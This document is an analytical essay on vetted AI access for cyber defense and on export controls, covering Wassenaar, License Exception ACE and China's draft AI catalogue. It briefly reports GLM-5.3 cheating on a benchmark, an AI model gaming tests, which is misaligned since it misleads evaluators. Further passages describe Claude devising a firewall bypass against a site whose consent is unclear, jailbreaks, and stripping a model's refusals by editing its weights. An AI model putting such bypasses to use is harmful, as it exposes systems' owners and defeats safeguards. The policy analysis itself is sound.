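Ian Carroll, an independent security researcher, belonged to the Cyber Verification Program when he used Claude Opus 4.7 to find a flaw in Front Gate Tickets, which handles ticketing for most major US music festivals. According to a Wired report that Jones Walker's lawyers summarized on Mondaq, Carroll gained administrator access and found a way to issue free tickets and see customer records. He reported the flaw, and Front Gate said it fixed the problem within 24 hours and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

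Carroll chose the target himself. According to jitendra.co, he was thinking of going to a festival in Las Vegas when he noticed that Front Gate sold the tickets. It is unclear whether the company had invited outsiders to test its systems.

Vetting gave Anthropic good reason to trust Carroll, but it could not establish whether Front Gate had agreed to the test, because that depended on another company and on a project he began only after he joined. The model could read his messages, but a criminal attacking the same site could also have claimed to be a researcher who planned to report the flaw. Only Carroll's later conduct confirmed that he intended to report it.

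The approval covered Carroll, but Claude did much of the work. Carroll said that Claude devised the method for getting past Front Gate's firewall largely on its own, faster than he could understand it. A careful researcher who cannot follow each step may accidentally go further than he intended or the system's owner allowed. According to Security Boulevard, Opus 4.7 was the first Claude model that Anthropic had trained to be worse at offensive cyber work than it could have been.

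The two companies now have different rules for such projects. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research and coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report flaws privately, as permitted internal use if the researchers follow the program's rules. OpenAI requires explicit authorization for any system the user does not own. If Front Gate had not given permission, the project would have broken OpenAI's rule but might have been allowed under Anthropic's.

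Carroll might also find Anthropic's program more restrictive today. As an individual, he could get only Defense Access, which covers confirming flaws. Anthropic reserves exploit development for organizations with Red Team Access, and a technique for getting past a firewall may count as exploit development.

Neither company can give permission on behalf of a target's owner. The June 2 order directed the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers without authorization, and it made no exception for users an AI company had verified.

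Accounts of the outcome also differ. OECD's *AI-Assisted Hacking Exposes Major US Music Festival Ticketing Vulnerability* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls the project an "AI-enabled attack" that exposed millions of records. Front Gate says nobody compromised customer information. It also told Android Authority (2026) that its checks would have caught any false tickets before anyone could use them.

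An AI company could ask for proof of the target owner's permission before each test. Anthropic already makes applicants who use a cloud provider run a command to prove that they administer the account they want to link, and it could ask the target's owner to do something similar. A forged contract would no longer work. But the rule would prevent research on companies that have never invited anyone to look for flaws, and some of those companies would stay vulnerable for longer.

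### Small firms and volunteer maintainers

A volunteer who maintains an open-source photo viewer would not have been an obvious candidate for Glasswing, even if thousands of companies used the viewer. Anthropic supported such projects indirectly, by donating $4 million to open-source security organizations. It has since promised another $35 million in usage credits.

The volunteer can now apply for Defense Access as an individual, but needs a paid Claude plan. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access without a well-known accreditation if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers and can document its work. These are reasonable signs that a firm is real, but they favor people who already work in the security industry, and a talented programmer who has just started a firm may have to wait.

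Many small organizations have no security staff. A rural hospital would gain little from permission to use Mythos if nobody there knew what to ask it. The June 2 order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

Anthropic is also putting Mythos inside security products that return only a particular result, such as a suggested fix. A hospital, for example, can use such a product but cannot ask the model for an exploit, so Anthropic has less need to check every user. Anthropic's own product, Claude Security, has used Mythos 5 to scan code since August, but only for customers on Enterprise plans.

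This limits what an attacker can request, though a repair still reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic says that customers use Claude Security on code they own. But an attacker could upload a copy of an open-source program, and Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it would know that someone else maintained the program.

### Stolen and shared accounts

A verified account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one because it has fewer safeguards. The account's owner has already passed the checks, so the thief doesn't need a convincing story or a forged contract. An employee can also misuse the employer's approval without stealing an account.

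Both companies therefore impose security rules on their verified users. Anthropic requires organizations with Defense Access to use at least multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). For Red Team Access, organizations must also attest that they control their testers' devices and outgoing network connections. OpenAI requires individual users of its most cyber-focused models to turn on stronger account protection, according to SecurityBrief UK.

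Some rules limit the damage after a theft. Anthropic accepts API keys, which are passwords that let a program use a model, for Defense Access only if they expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will reject all API keys for that tier, as it already does for the two higher tiers. An attacker who controls a tester's computer could still work through an open session, so Anthropic would have to notice the change in behavior.

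The limits of 75 and 25 users leave fewer accounts to steal, but a large bank must choose which of its testers get access. A much smaller limit might make theft rarer, but it would tempt colleagues to share accounts, making it harder for Anthropic to tell who sent a request.

### Who decides which defenders qualify

Vetted access gives private companies a role that resembles licensing. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that AI companies are becoming "de facto gatekeepers" who must judge users' intentions while also having commercial incentives. Anthropic and OpenAI earn money when they approve a customer, but they may suffer badly if that customer causes a public disaster, which encourages them to prefer large, familiar organizations.

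Involving the government could correct some of these incentives, since officials know about threats that companies cannot see. But it also lets officials reward allies or punish critics. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the June 2 order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, warning of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that a realistic concern, although there is no public evidence that officials have rejected a defender for political reasons.

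Secrecy makes such abuse harder to detect. Publishing the technical details of the government's tests might help attackers or developers get around them, but officials could publish the criteria for trusted partners without revealing the tests. A utility could then check whether it had failed a security requirement or been rejected despite meeting them all.

Someone refused an ordinary export license can appeal, but under Anthropic's guide a rejected defender can only reapply, with no independent review. The defender can also apply to OpenAI, which may judge the same evidence differently, but this would help much less if the same officials advised both companies.

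## Writing the distinction into export rules

Anthropic and OpenAI can judge hard cases one at a time and change their access rules within days, but an export rule has to define the dangerous item in advance, in words that apply to every exporter. Wassenaar Arrangement members tried to do this for spyware in 2013, and China proposed its own rules for AI in October 2026.

### The definition of intrusion software

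The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 states, including the United States, Russia and most of the European Union. Its members agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use items to control, and each state then writes those lists into its own law. In December 2013, after reports that repressive governments were using European spyware against activists and journalists, the members added controls related to "intrusion software".

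Their definition requires the software to be "specially designed" or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat "protective countermeasures". The software must also either extract or change data, or modify a program's "standard execution path" so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The exploit for the photo viewer fits this definition. It defeats the random memory layout and the sandbox, which the definition gives as examples of protective countermeasures, and it makes the viewer carry out instructions hidden in a caption. A photo that only crashes the viewer does not fit. The definition describes a technique that some harmful attacks don't use. The attack on Lunary, the online service that let any user delete another customer's project, apparently does not fit because it did not need to hide from antivirus software or defeat any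 memory protection.

The definition of intrusion software also leaves out who is using the software and whether the system's owner has agreed, so it covers a penetration tester's exploit on the same terms as a criminal's.

The members controlled the systems and programs used for the "generation, operation or delivery" of intrusion software, or for communicating with it, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, because a traveller who took an infected phone abroad would then have been exporting spyware. The controls fit a spyware company's business fairly well, since the company sells a control panel, a way of getting the spyware onto phones and the knowledge needed to keep it working.

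The 2013 language also describes much of the security industry. A researcher who tells a foreign software maker how an attacker could defeat its protections is also explaining how to develop intrusion software. Testing firms buy products that generate exploits and deliver them to a client's machines. After a break-in, an American response team may need to send its analysis of the attacker's code to colleagues in Germany the same night. Katie Moussouris, who served on the US expert group that later renegotiated the text, writes for Luta Security that the language "inadvertently" covered vulnerability disclosure, incident response and coordinated defense, and threatened "catastrophic delays".

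### The 2015 proposal

The European Union began applying the new controls at the end of 2014. BIS proposed its version on May 20, 2015, and asked for comments. The proposal would have required a license to send the controlled items anywhere except Canada. BIS would normally have refused licenses for items with zero-day or rootkit capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine).

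In response to fears that it would require licenses for bug reports, BIS explained that information about a vulnerability was not controlled merely because it described one, and that published research remained outside the EAR. A report that only pointed out the photo viewer's missing length check would therefore not have needed a license.

But a maker that doubts a flaw is serious will often ask how an attacker could exploit it, and the researcher's answer could be controlled technology. She would normally send it privately, so the exception for published material would not apply. She could avoid the license requirement by posting her full explanation online, but attackers could then read it before the maker fixed the flaw.

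BIS received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google wrote that it might have to request thousands or tens of thousands of licenses. Its security staff came from many countries and worked with software makers in many others, so handling one flaw could involve both exports and deemed exports. Licensing could also use up the time before a flaw was made public. An ordinary application can take 90 days, and Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in other companies' software, generally published its findings 90 days after telling the maker.

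That summer, BIS said it would write a new proposal instead of finishing this one. In early 2016, the US government decided to ask the other Wassenaar members to change the text itself. They did not agree on the main changes that year, but they did in December 2017.

### The 2017 exemptions

The members kept the definition of intrusion software and exempted two activities from the controls on technology. The first is vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying a vulnerability and reporting it to, or analyzing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation" for the purpose of resolving it. The second is cyber incident response, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the same kind of recipient in order to address it.

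These exemptions depend on who receives the information and for what purpose, not on how dangerous it is. The researcher may send the maker of the photo viewer a complete explanation of how to take control of the program. If she sends the same explanation to a broker who buys flaws for a spyware company, the exemption does not apply, because she is not disclosing it for repair. The members wrote the exemptions this way after they had given up trying to distinguish attack from defense by the technical material.

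They also made smaller changes to the controls on tools. They exempted software that only delivers updates with the owner's permission, and used the narrower term "command and control" in place of the broad reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software.

The exemptions have gaps. They cover technology but not software, so a researcher who sends a controlled program that generates exploits cannot rely on them. They also require the recipient to have some responsibility for the repair. A friend in Brazil who helps the researcher understand the crash has no such responsibility, even though his help might improve her report.

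### License Exception ACE

BIS adopted the revised controls in an October 2021 rule that took effect in March 2022. The same rule created License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send controlled cybersecurity items without applying to BIS for a license if the export meets certain conditions. Without ACE, these items would need a license for every destination except Canada.

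An exporter can work through section 740.22 of the EAR, which contains ACE, as a series of questions. The table omits the separate controls on network surveillance equipment.

| Step | Question | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Is it a controlled cybersecurity item? | If not, the exporter does not need ACE. Published software is outside the EAR, and the 2017 exemptions remove technology sent for disclosure or incident response |
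| Destination | Is it going to a country such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea? | ACE is unavailable |
| Government end user | Is the recipient a government body in Country Group D, which includes China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Israel? | ACE is unavailable, apart from narrow exceptions for certain recipients in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| Private end user | Is the recipient a private body in one of the more restricted parts of Group D, such as China or Russia? | ACE is generally unavailable, but banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of US companies can still qualify |
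| Purpose | Is the export for vulnerability disclosure or incident response? | If so, ACE is available again for a private recipient in those countries |
| Knowledge | Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without its owner's authorization? | ACE is unavailable, whoever the recipient is |

Suppose a private company in Shenzhen makes the photo viewer, and a researcher in Ohio finds the flaw. She sends the company an explanation of the missing length check and how an attacker could use it to take control of the program. Even if this explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software, the 2017 exemption applies at the first step because she is sending it to the people who can repair the flaw, so she needs neither a license nor ACE.

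The company then asks for the program she used to generate versions of the exploit, so that it can test its repair thoroughly. If that program is a controlled item, the exemption for technology no longer covers her. According to the table, she cannot normally send the program to a private company in China under ACE, but she can if it is for vulnerability disclosure. If a Chinese government agency maintained the viewer, she would have to apply for a license even for that purpose.

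The last step is harder because China has, since 2021, required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to its industry ministry within two days. The researcher might expect the authorities to learn of the flaw before every user has the fix. That expectation alone probably doesn't give her reason to know that someone will use her program to break into a system, but an email from the company proposing such a break-in would.

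Suppose a company in Virginia sells a tool that delivers exploits to phones and then controls the phones. The export rules clearly cover this tool. If the buyer is a Saudi intelligence agency, the company cannot use ACE because the agency is a government body in Group D, even if the agency promises to test only its own phones. The company must apply for a license, which BIS may grant or refuse.

Germany is not in Group D. If a German agency wants the tool to test its own staff's phones, the company can sell it under ACE. If the police want to break into suspects' phones, the sale appears to fail the knowledge test, because the suspects have not authorized the access. A court order may make the search lawful in Germany, but the test as written refers to authorization by the system's owner, operator or administrator. The Virginia company would then need a license to sell to a close US ally,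 though BIS might well grant one.

ACE depends mostly on facts an exporter can learn during a sale. The Virginia company has a named customer, a contract and probably months of correspondence about what the customer wants.

### China's Announcement No. 48

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports (商务部, 2026, Announcement No. 48). Companies may not export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2025 catalogue. They need a license to export a restricted one. Six of the AI technologies would be prohibited and 17 restricted, according to the law firm JT&N's article *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

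Under the proposed cyber entries, the ministries would prohibit the export of AI technology for assisting network attacks and for generating and mutating malicious code. They would restrict the export of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery when it meets the technical conditions in its entry. JT&N says vulnerability discovery is treated more lightly because it is used in both defense and attack.

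IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation to reporters. The ministry said that technology for generating malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, the defense industry and core government systems, and that non-state groups might obtain it. JT&N reports that the prohibited entries include conditions on use that refer to these systems. The ministries have therefore based the restrictions on both what a technology does and what it is meant to be used for.

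This division resembles the one between low-risk and high-risk work in Anthropic's usage policy. A system that finds the photo viewer's missing length check would be restricted, and one that keeps rewriting ransomware so that antivirus programs miss it would be prohibited. Proofs of concept and exploits are harder to place, because a good discovery system often proves that a flaw is real by triggering it. If a company added this feature to make its results more reliable, officials could view its product as an attack tool.

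The ministry has not described an exclusion for reporting vulnerabilities or responding to incidents. Chinese researchers may not need one, since a report about a flaw differs from the technology that found it, and the ministry says the controls do not cover products made with a controlled technology. But China's 2021 vulnerability rules already forbid giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organizations or individuals other than the maker of the affected product. Like the 2017 exemption, this rule depends on who receives the information.

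### The thresholds for models and agents

The draft contains separate tests for large models. A company would need a license to export the core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of training compute
- at least two trillion parameters, meaning the learned numbers that make up its weights
- a "global leading" level of capability, meaning a place in the world's top ten

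Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture and methods for making training or use more efficient.

The compute threshold matches the one in the US AI Diffusion Rule and would currently affect nobody. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it by October 20, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth of that compute. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed the parameter threshold.

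A parameter threshold fits Chinese models better than a compute threshold because many Chinese developers build very large models that use only a small part of their network for each task, and so need less training compute than their size suggests. But ChinaTalk points out that developers choose how many parameters a model has and could design their next one to stay just below two trillion.

The third condition is the vaguest. The ranking may concern overall performance, specialized abilities, how often people use the model, safety or training efficiency. A model that ranked tenth in the world for refusing harmful requests could apparently need a license for that reason. The draft also does not name an organization to do the ranking.

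The draft would also prohibit the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes important data and the two-trillion threshold as parts of one test, but JT&N treats them as separate. Under JT&N's reading, a small model could need a license because of its training data. One of the exceptions covers models whose important data is no more than 0.1% of the total, if the developer also meets several safety conditions.

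AI agents have their own numerical tests. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the journalist 荣 (2026) lists three abilities that would each be enough to make an agent technology restricted.

| Ability | Minimum level |
|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in dividing the task and 90% success on the steps |
| Working with other agents | At least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent and agreeing at least 85% of the time |
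| Using tools | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing them and 90% success when combining three or more |

These figures are more precise than anything in the Wassenaar text, but they don't account for how hard the task is. An agent might complete 20 steps of arranging a business trip and fail at the second step of a network intrusion. A success rate of 90% per step is also a lower standard than it sounds, since an agent that cannot retry would finish only about 12% of 20-step chains.

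The draft would prohibit an agent with abilities at this level if its maker designed it specially or mainly for sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure, the defense industry or core government work. According to the same article, the draft uses the restricted entry's figures as the standard for high performance. The purpose an agent at this level was designed for therefore determines whether it is restricted or prohibited.

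### What China counts as an export

According to IT之家, the commerce ministry said publicly that a company does not export a restricted model when it lets foreigners use it through an API, an app, a website or an online software service. Lutnick had left this question open in his letter to Anthropic. Installing the model abroad is an export, though a company that uses its own cloud servers there can qualify for an automatic license.

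A French student could therefore use a restricted Chinese model from Paris without a Chinese export license, whereas Lutnick's order required a license for the same student to use Fable 5. The Chinese approach protects the model's technology but lets companies sell its answers abroad, and it does little to stop someone from using those answers in an attack. The ministry's statement concerns restricted large models, so it leaves unclear whether a company may offer a prohibited attack technology as an online service.

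The draft treats open-weight models even more leniently. It excludes technology that is already public, and the ministry plans automatic licenses for companies that want to open-source restricted AI technology. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. 荣 contrasts Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, whose open versions would be excluded, with ERNIE 5.0, which has more than two trillion parameters but is closed. The exclusion makes sense if officials mainly want to stop foreign buyers from acquiring private technology, but it is hard to justify as a cyber defense because foreign attackers can download the open models too.

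Although the list is still a draft, companies must already register with the commerce ministry before exporting any of the 40 technologies. This also applies to exports that began before October 16. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. The ministry can require registration in other situations by sending a notice. The notice resembles an is-informed letter, but it requires the recipient to provide information, not to obtain a license.

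Companies must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the draft list. ChinaTalk found no such registration requirement in earlier revisions of the catalogue and thinks the government wants the information before it finalizes the rules.

The comment period ended on November 15. Two days later, JT&N still described the proposed prohibitions and license requirements as a draft and said only the registration duty was in force. It warned companies not to rely on the planned automatic licenses until the ministries publish a final text.

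### Applying the tests to a general-purpose model

Together, the Wassenaar and Chinese texts use four kinds of test, all of which are easier to apply to a single product or sale than to a general-purpose model that can write exploits and has millions of users.

| Test | Where it appears | Sale of a phone-hacking tool | Access to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | "Specially designed" in the Wassenaar text, malicious-code generation in China's draft | The product's features show what it does | The model can write an exploit, but that is one of countless things it can do |
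| Purpose | The 2017 exemptions, the sensitive uses in China's draft | The contract and correspondence provide evidence | The purpose can change with every prompt |
| Recipient | The country groups and end users in ACE | The seller has a named buyer | The provider knows who the user is only if it checks |
| Numerical threshold | Compute, parameters and agent abilities in China's draft | Mostly irrelevant, since a dangerous tool can be tiny | Easy to apply, but it measures the model's size or general ability |

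The function test probably wouldn't cover Fable 5. The Wassenaar controls apply to software specially designed or modified for the "generation" of intrusion software. A model does generate intrusion software when it writes an exploit. But if Fable 5's hacking ability came from general improvements, as Anthropic says Mythos Preview's did, it would be odd to call the model specially designed for hacking. The US definition of "specially designed" also excludes some software that its maker developed for general purposes.

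GPT-5.5-Cyber comes closer to fitting the controls because OpenAI adapted it for security work. A product that connected a model to a library of exploits and a control server, and was offered to police forces, would fit best. The controls would cover that product, but might not cover the model inside it. A skilled attacker could build something similar at home with ordinary access to the model.

Of the four tests, a developer can apply only the numerical threshold to a general-purpose model before anyone has used it. BIS could have put a threshold based on hacking tests in a temporary 0Y521 listing, but even that would identify a dangerous model without separating the defenders who use it from the attackers.

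Purpose and recipient separate defensive from offensive cyber research, which is why the Wassenaar members turned to those tests in 2017. A sensible rule for models would probably use a threshold to decide which models need a license, then exempt certain users and purposes.

### An exemption for model access

Such an exemption could combine the 2017 wording with the knowledge test from ACE:

> A license requirement for access to a model does not apply when the model is used for vulnerability disclosure, vulnerability repair or cyber incident response. "Vulnerability repair" means finding or correcting a vulnerability, or testing the correction, by or for those responsible for the affected software. This exemption does not apply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user will affect an information system without its owner's authorization.

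The following table applies this wording to five users, assuming that each is a foreign person who would otherwise need a license.

| User | Result | What the provider can tell |
|---|---|---|
| The Canadian maintainer of the photo viewer, who asks for a repair and a test | Exempt | She can prove that she controls the project |
| A German company's response team, which asks the model to analyze malware from its own network | Exempt | The company can verify itself in advance |
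| A researcher who repeats Amazon's tests | Exempt for code he wrote, doubtful for open-source code that others maintain | The request does not show who is responsible for the code |
| A researcher who breaks into a ticketing website to report a flaw, without having asked the owner | Disclosure under the first sentence, but excluded by the last if the provider has reason to know | His good faith becomes clear only when he reports the flaw |
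| A criminal who asks for a repair to the photo viewer so that he can attack people who have not installed it | Not exempt | His request can be identical to the maintainer's |

The exemption works best for the first two users, who resemble the people the Wassenaar members had in mind. Both are responsible for a system and can prove it. Their nationality doesn't matter, so living in Toronto would not disqualify the maintainer.

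The wording conflicts when applied to the researcher at the ticketing company. He intends to disclose the flaw, as the exemption allows, but he may enter the system without authorization, which the last sentence excludes. Deleting that sentence would protect him, but also any intruder who later claimed to have been planning a report. Keeping it would favor researchers whose targets have invited them.

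The researcher who relied on the 2017 exemption knew why she was sending the information and chose the recipient herself. If the export were access to a model, Anthropic would be the exporter, and its use of the exemption would depend on the purpose of a customer it may never have met. After receiving the model's answer, the customer could send it to the software's maker or a spyware company, or keep it.

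Much would therefore depend on what gives a provider "reason to know". Anthropic would block many legitimate requests to avoid penalties if a suspicious prompt were enough, while a standard that required a confession would extend the exemption to almost any attacker who wrote carefully. BIS could reduce this uncertainty with a safe harbor, a rule that protects a provider from penalties if it has taken set precautions. The provider might have to verify the user, obtain a written statement of the work, keep records and act on signs of misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI already require similar precautions for vetted access.

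With the exemption in place in June, Anthropic could probably have kept Mythos 5 available to many of its approved partners' foreign employees, because it knew the organizations and their defensive work. Anthropic would still have needed a license for their penetration tests and other work outside the exemption. Fable 5 would almost certainly have gone offline anyway. Its customers used it for everything from spreadsheets to essays, and an exemption for cyber defense would not have covered those uses or helped Anthropic identify its foreign customers.

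## What restrictions cost defenders and deny attackers

A carefully written exemption would keep more defenders at work, but a restriction also has to deny attackers something they cannot get elsewhere. If Fable 5 goes offline and a criminal can do the same job with another model, the restriction barely delays him. If no other model can do it, he has to wait until one can, but defenders who have also lost Fable 5 will repair fewer flaws in the meantime. The restriction improves security only if the attacks it prevents during that time would have done more harm than the attacks that exploit the flaws it kept defenders from repairing.

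How long a restriction delays an attacker depends on the available substitutes. The attacker can use another company's closed model if they get past its safeguards. Open-weight models are more dependable because nobody can withdraw them or monitor their use.

### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. It gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks with five attempts at each, then found older closed models with similar scores and counted the months between release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched two models from February, Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model from November 2025, a lag of 7 months. AISI had earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between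 January and September 2025.

The range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. In The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking. AISI treats its network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks. It did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A bigger limitation is that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest advances AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its estimate did not predict how soon an open model would match those two.

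The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was still well short of the leading US models when AISI and CAISI jointly tested it shortly before the company published its weights. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not run an attacker's code with any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models did so with 20. Kimi K3 did complete The Last Ones in one of ten runs.

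Those scores understate how useful Kimi K3 is to a criminal, because the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), so a criminal may find it more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

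GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview in August. Its developer, Z.ai, considered it so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). When Anthropic then ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). On this test, an open model nearly matched Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it.

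Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 was further behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses an Epoch AI index that combines many cyber benchmarks and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview. ExploitBench uses public flaws that GLM-5.3 may have seen in training, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the model's scores. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai.

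An earlier estimate from Lyptus Research, which The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes, falls within the same range.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | 70 short cyber tasks |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | Simulated network attacks |
| Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 5.7 months | A study of 291 tasks |
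| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | An index of cyber benchmarks |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Less than 5 months, to nearly match Mythos Preview | ExploitBench |

These lags may not hold for the next large advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. An open model six months behind that trend would therefore have needed more than a year to catch up with Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 caught up faster than that on ExploitBench, but apparently not on Epoch's broader index.

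On some tasks there may be no lag. In November, the Israeli company A Security tested seven models on web applications in which it had planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, level with the best closed model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* notes that A Security created the applications for the test, so no model could have memorized the answers. But the models ran inside A Security's own attack system, and their ranking might have been different in another. If the result holds more widely, withdrawing a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash would deny very little to attackers of ordinary websites.

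The best closed models have pulled ahead again. AISI's Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

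AISI had again switched off the safeguards. The network had no security staff, and a mistake in its router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. AISI has not yet reported how other developers' models do on Zero Energy, so it is unclear how far an open model would get.

### Control before and after publication

Export rules mostly stop applying once a developer publishes a model's weights, because published software and technology are generally outside the EAR. Even the AI Diffusion Rule, as quoted in *The open weight paradox*, made an exception for published weights. The exception also mattered abroad because, according to National Law Review, the rule covered weights that foreign companies had trained in data centers built around US chips.

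Even if the law changed and BIS ordered American websites to remove GLM-5.3, a criminal who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government should still find a way to restrict open models that fail a safety review. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only legitimate American users.

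A developer that releases a model's weights also loses control of its safeguards. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreaks well. Anthropic's researchers did this with GLM-5.3 by altering its weights so that it refused less often, and the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work if they apply at the right points. The clearest such point is the supply of chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began considering exports of Nvidia's H200-class chips to China case by case. One condition, according to National Law Review, is that cloud companies receiving the chips promise not to transfer weights trained on them. Chip controls work slowly because they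 don't affect existing models, and some restricted chips still get through. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced, export-controlled Nvidia chips.

BIS can also require a license for the unpublished weights of an American model, and the developer can protect them against theft. Safety classifiers may limit what a competitor can copy through distillation. Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests that this would explain why Kimi K3 is good at programming but weak at exploits, since Anthropic's classifiers would have kept most of the offensive material out of those answers. If this hypothesis is right, the classifiers lengthen the lag even while the model stays on sale.

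The last chance to restrict an open-weight model comes just before its publication, when only the developer and the Chinese government can restrict a Chinese model. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks at this stage. China's draft export rules would add little restriction here because they are lenient toward open-weight models.

### What each side lost in June

During the 18 days of the June order, no open-weight model could fully replace Mythos 5. The best one available, GLM-5.2, came out in mid-June and could not build a complete exploit for any of the flaws in ExploitBench.

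Most attackers had never had Mythos 5's full abilities. The order denied an ordinary attacker only what he could have got from Fable 5 despite its classifiers. That was almost nothing if, as Anthropic says, Amazon's technique produced nothing that weaker models couldn't. But an attacker with an undisclosed universal jailbreak may have lost a great deal. Measurements of how far open-weight models lag behind frontier models cannot show how much attackers lost, because they don't account for safeguards.

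The US defenders on Lutnick's list went without Mythos 5 for two weeks, and foreign defenders waited longer. The number of repairs this delayed is much harder to establish.

The best-known warnings were predictions. In the week after the order, security leaders told Axios that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities defenders already relied on. Alex Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models cannot do defensive security research. After the order ended, Katie Moussouris wrote for Luta Security that pressure on every American developer to add oversensitive safeguards would leave the organizations that most need help more exposed. These are informed judgments about incentives, but none includes a count of flaws that stayed open because a team had lost the model. Keir Starmer's request for a British exemption suggests that an allied government expected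 to lose something, but not how much.

In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Project Glasswing had helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If members found 10,000 at an even rate over five months, they would have found about 900 every two weeks. The suspension probably delayed fewer discoveries than that, since members could use other models and resume their searches afterwards. But 900 is a rough estimate and could be too low, because Anthropic was expanding the project in June. It also doesn't show how many flaws members repaired. Weekly counts of the flaws that members reported and repaired before, during and after the suspension would be much better evidence.

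### The case for delay

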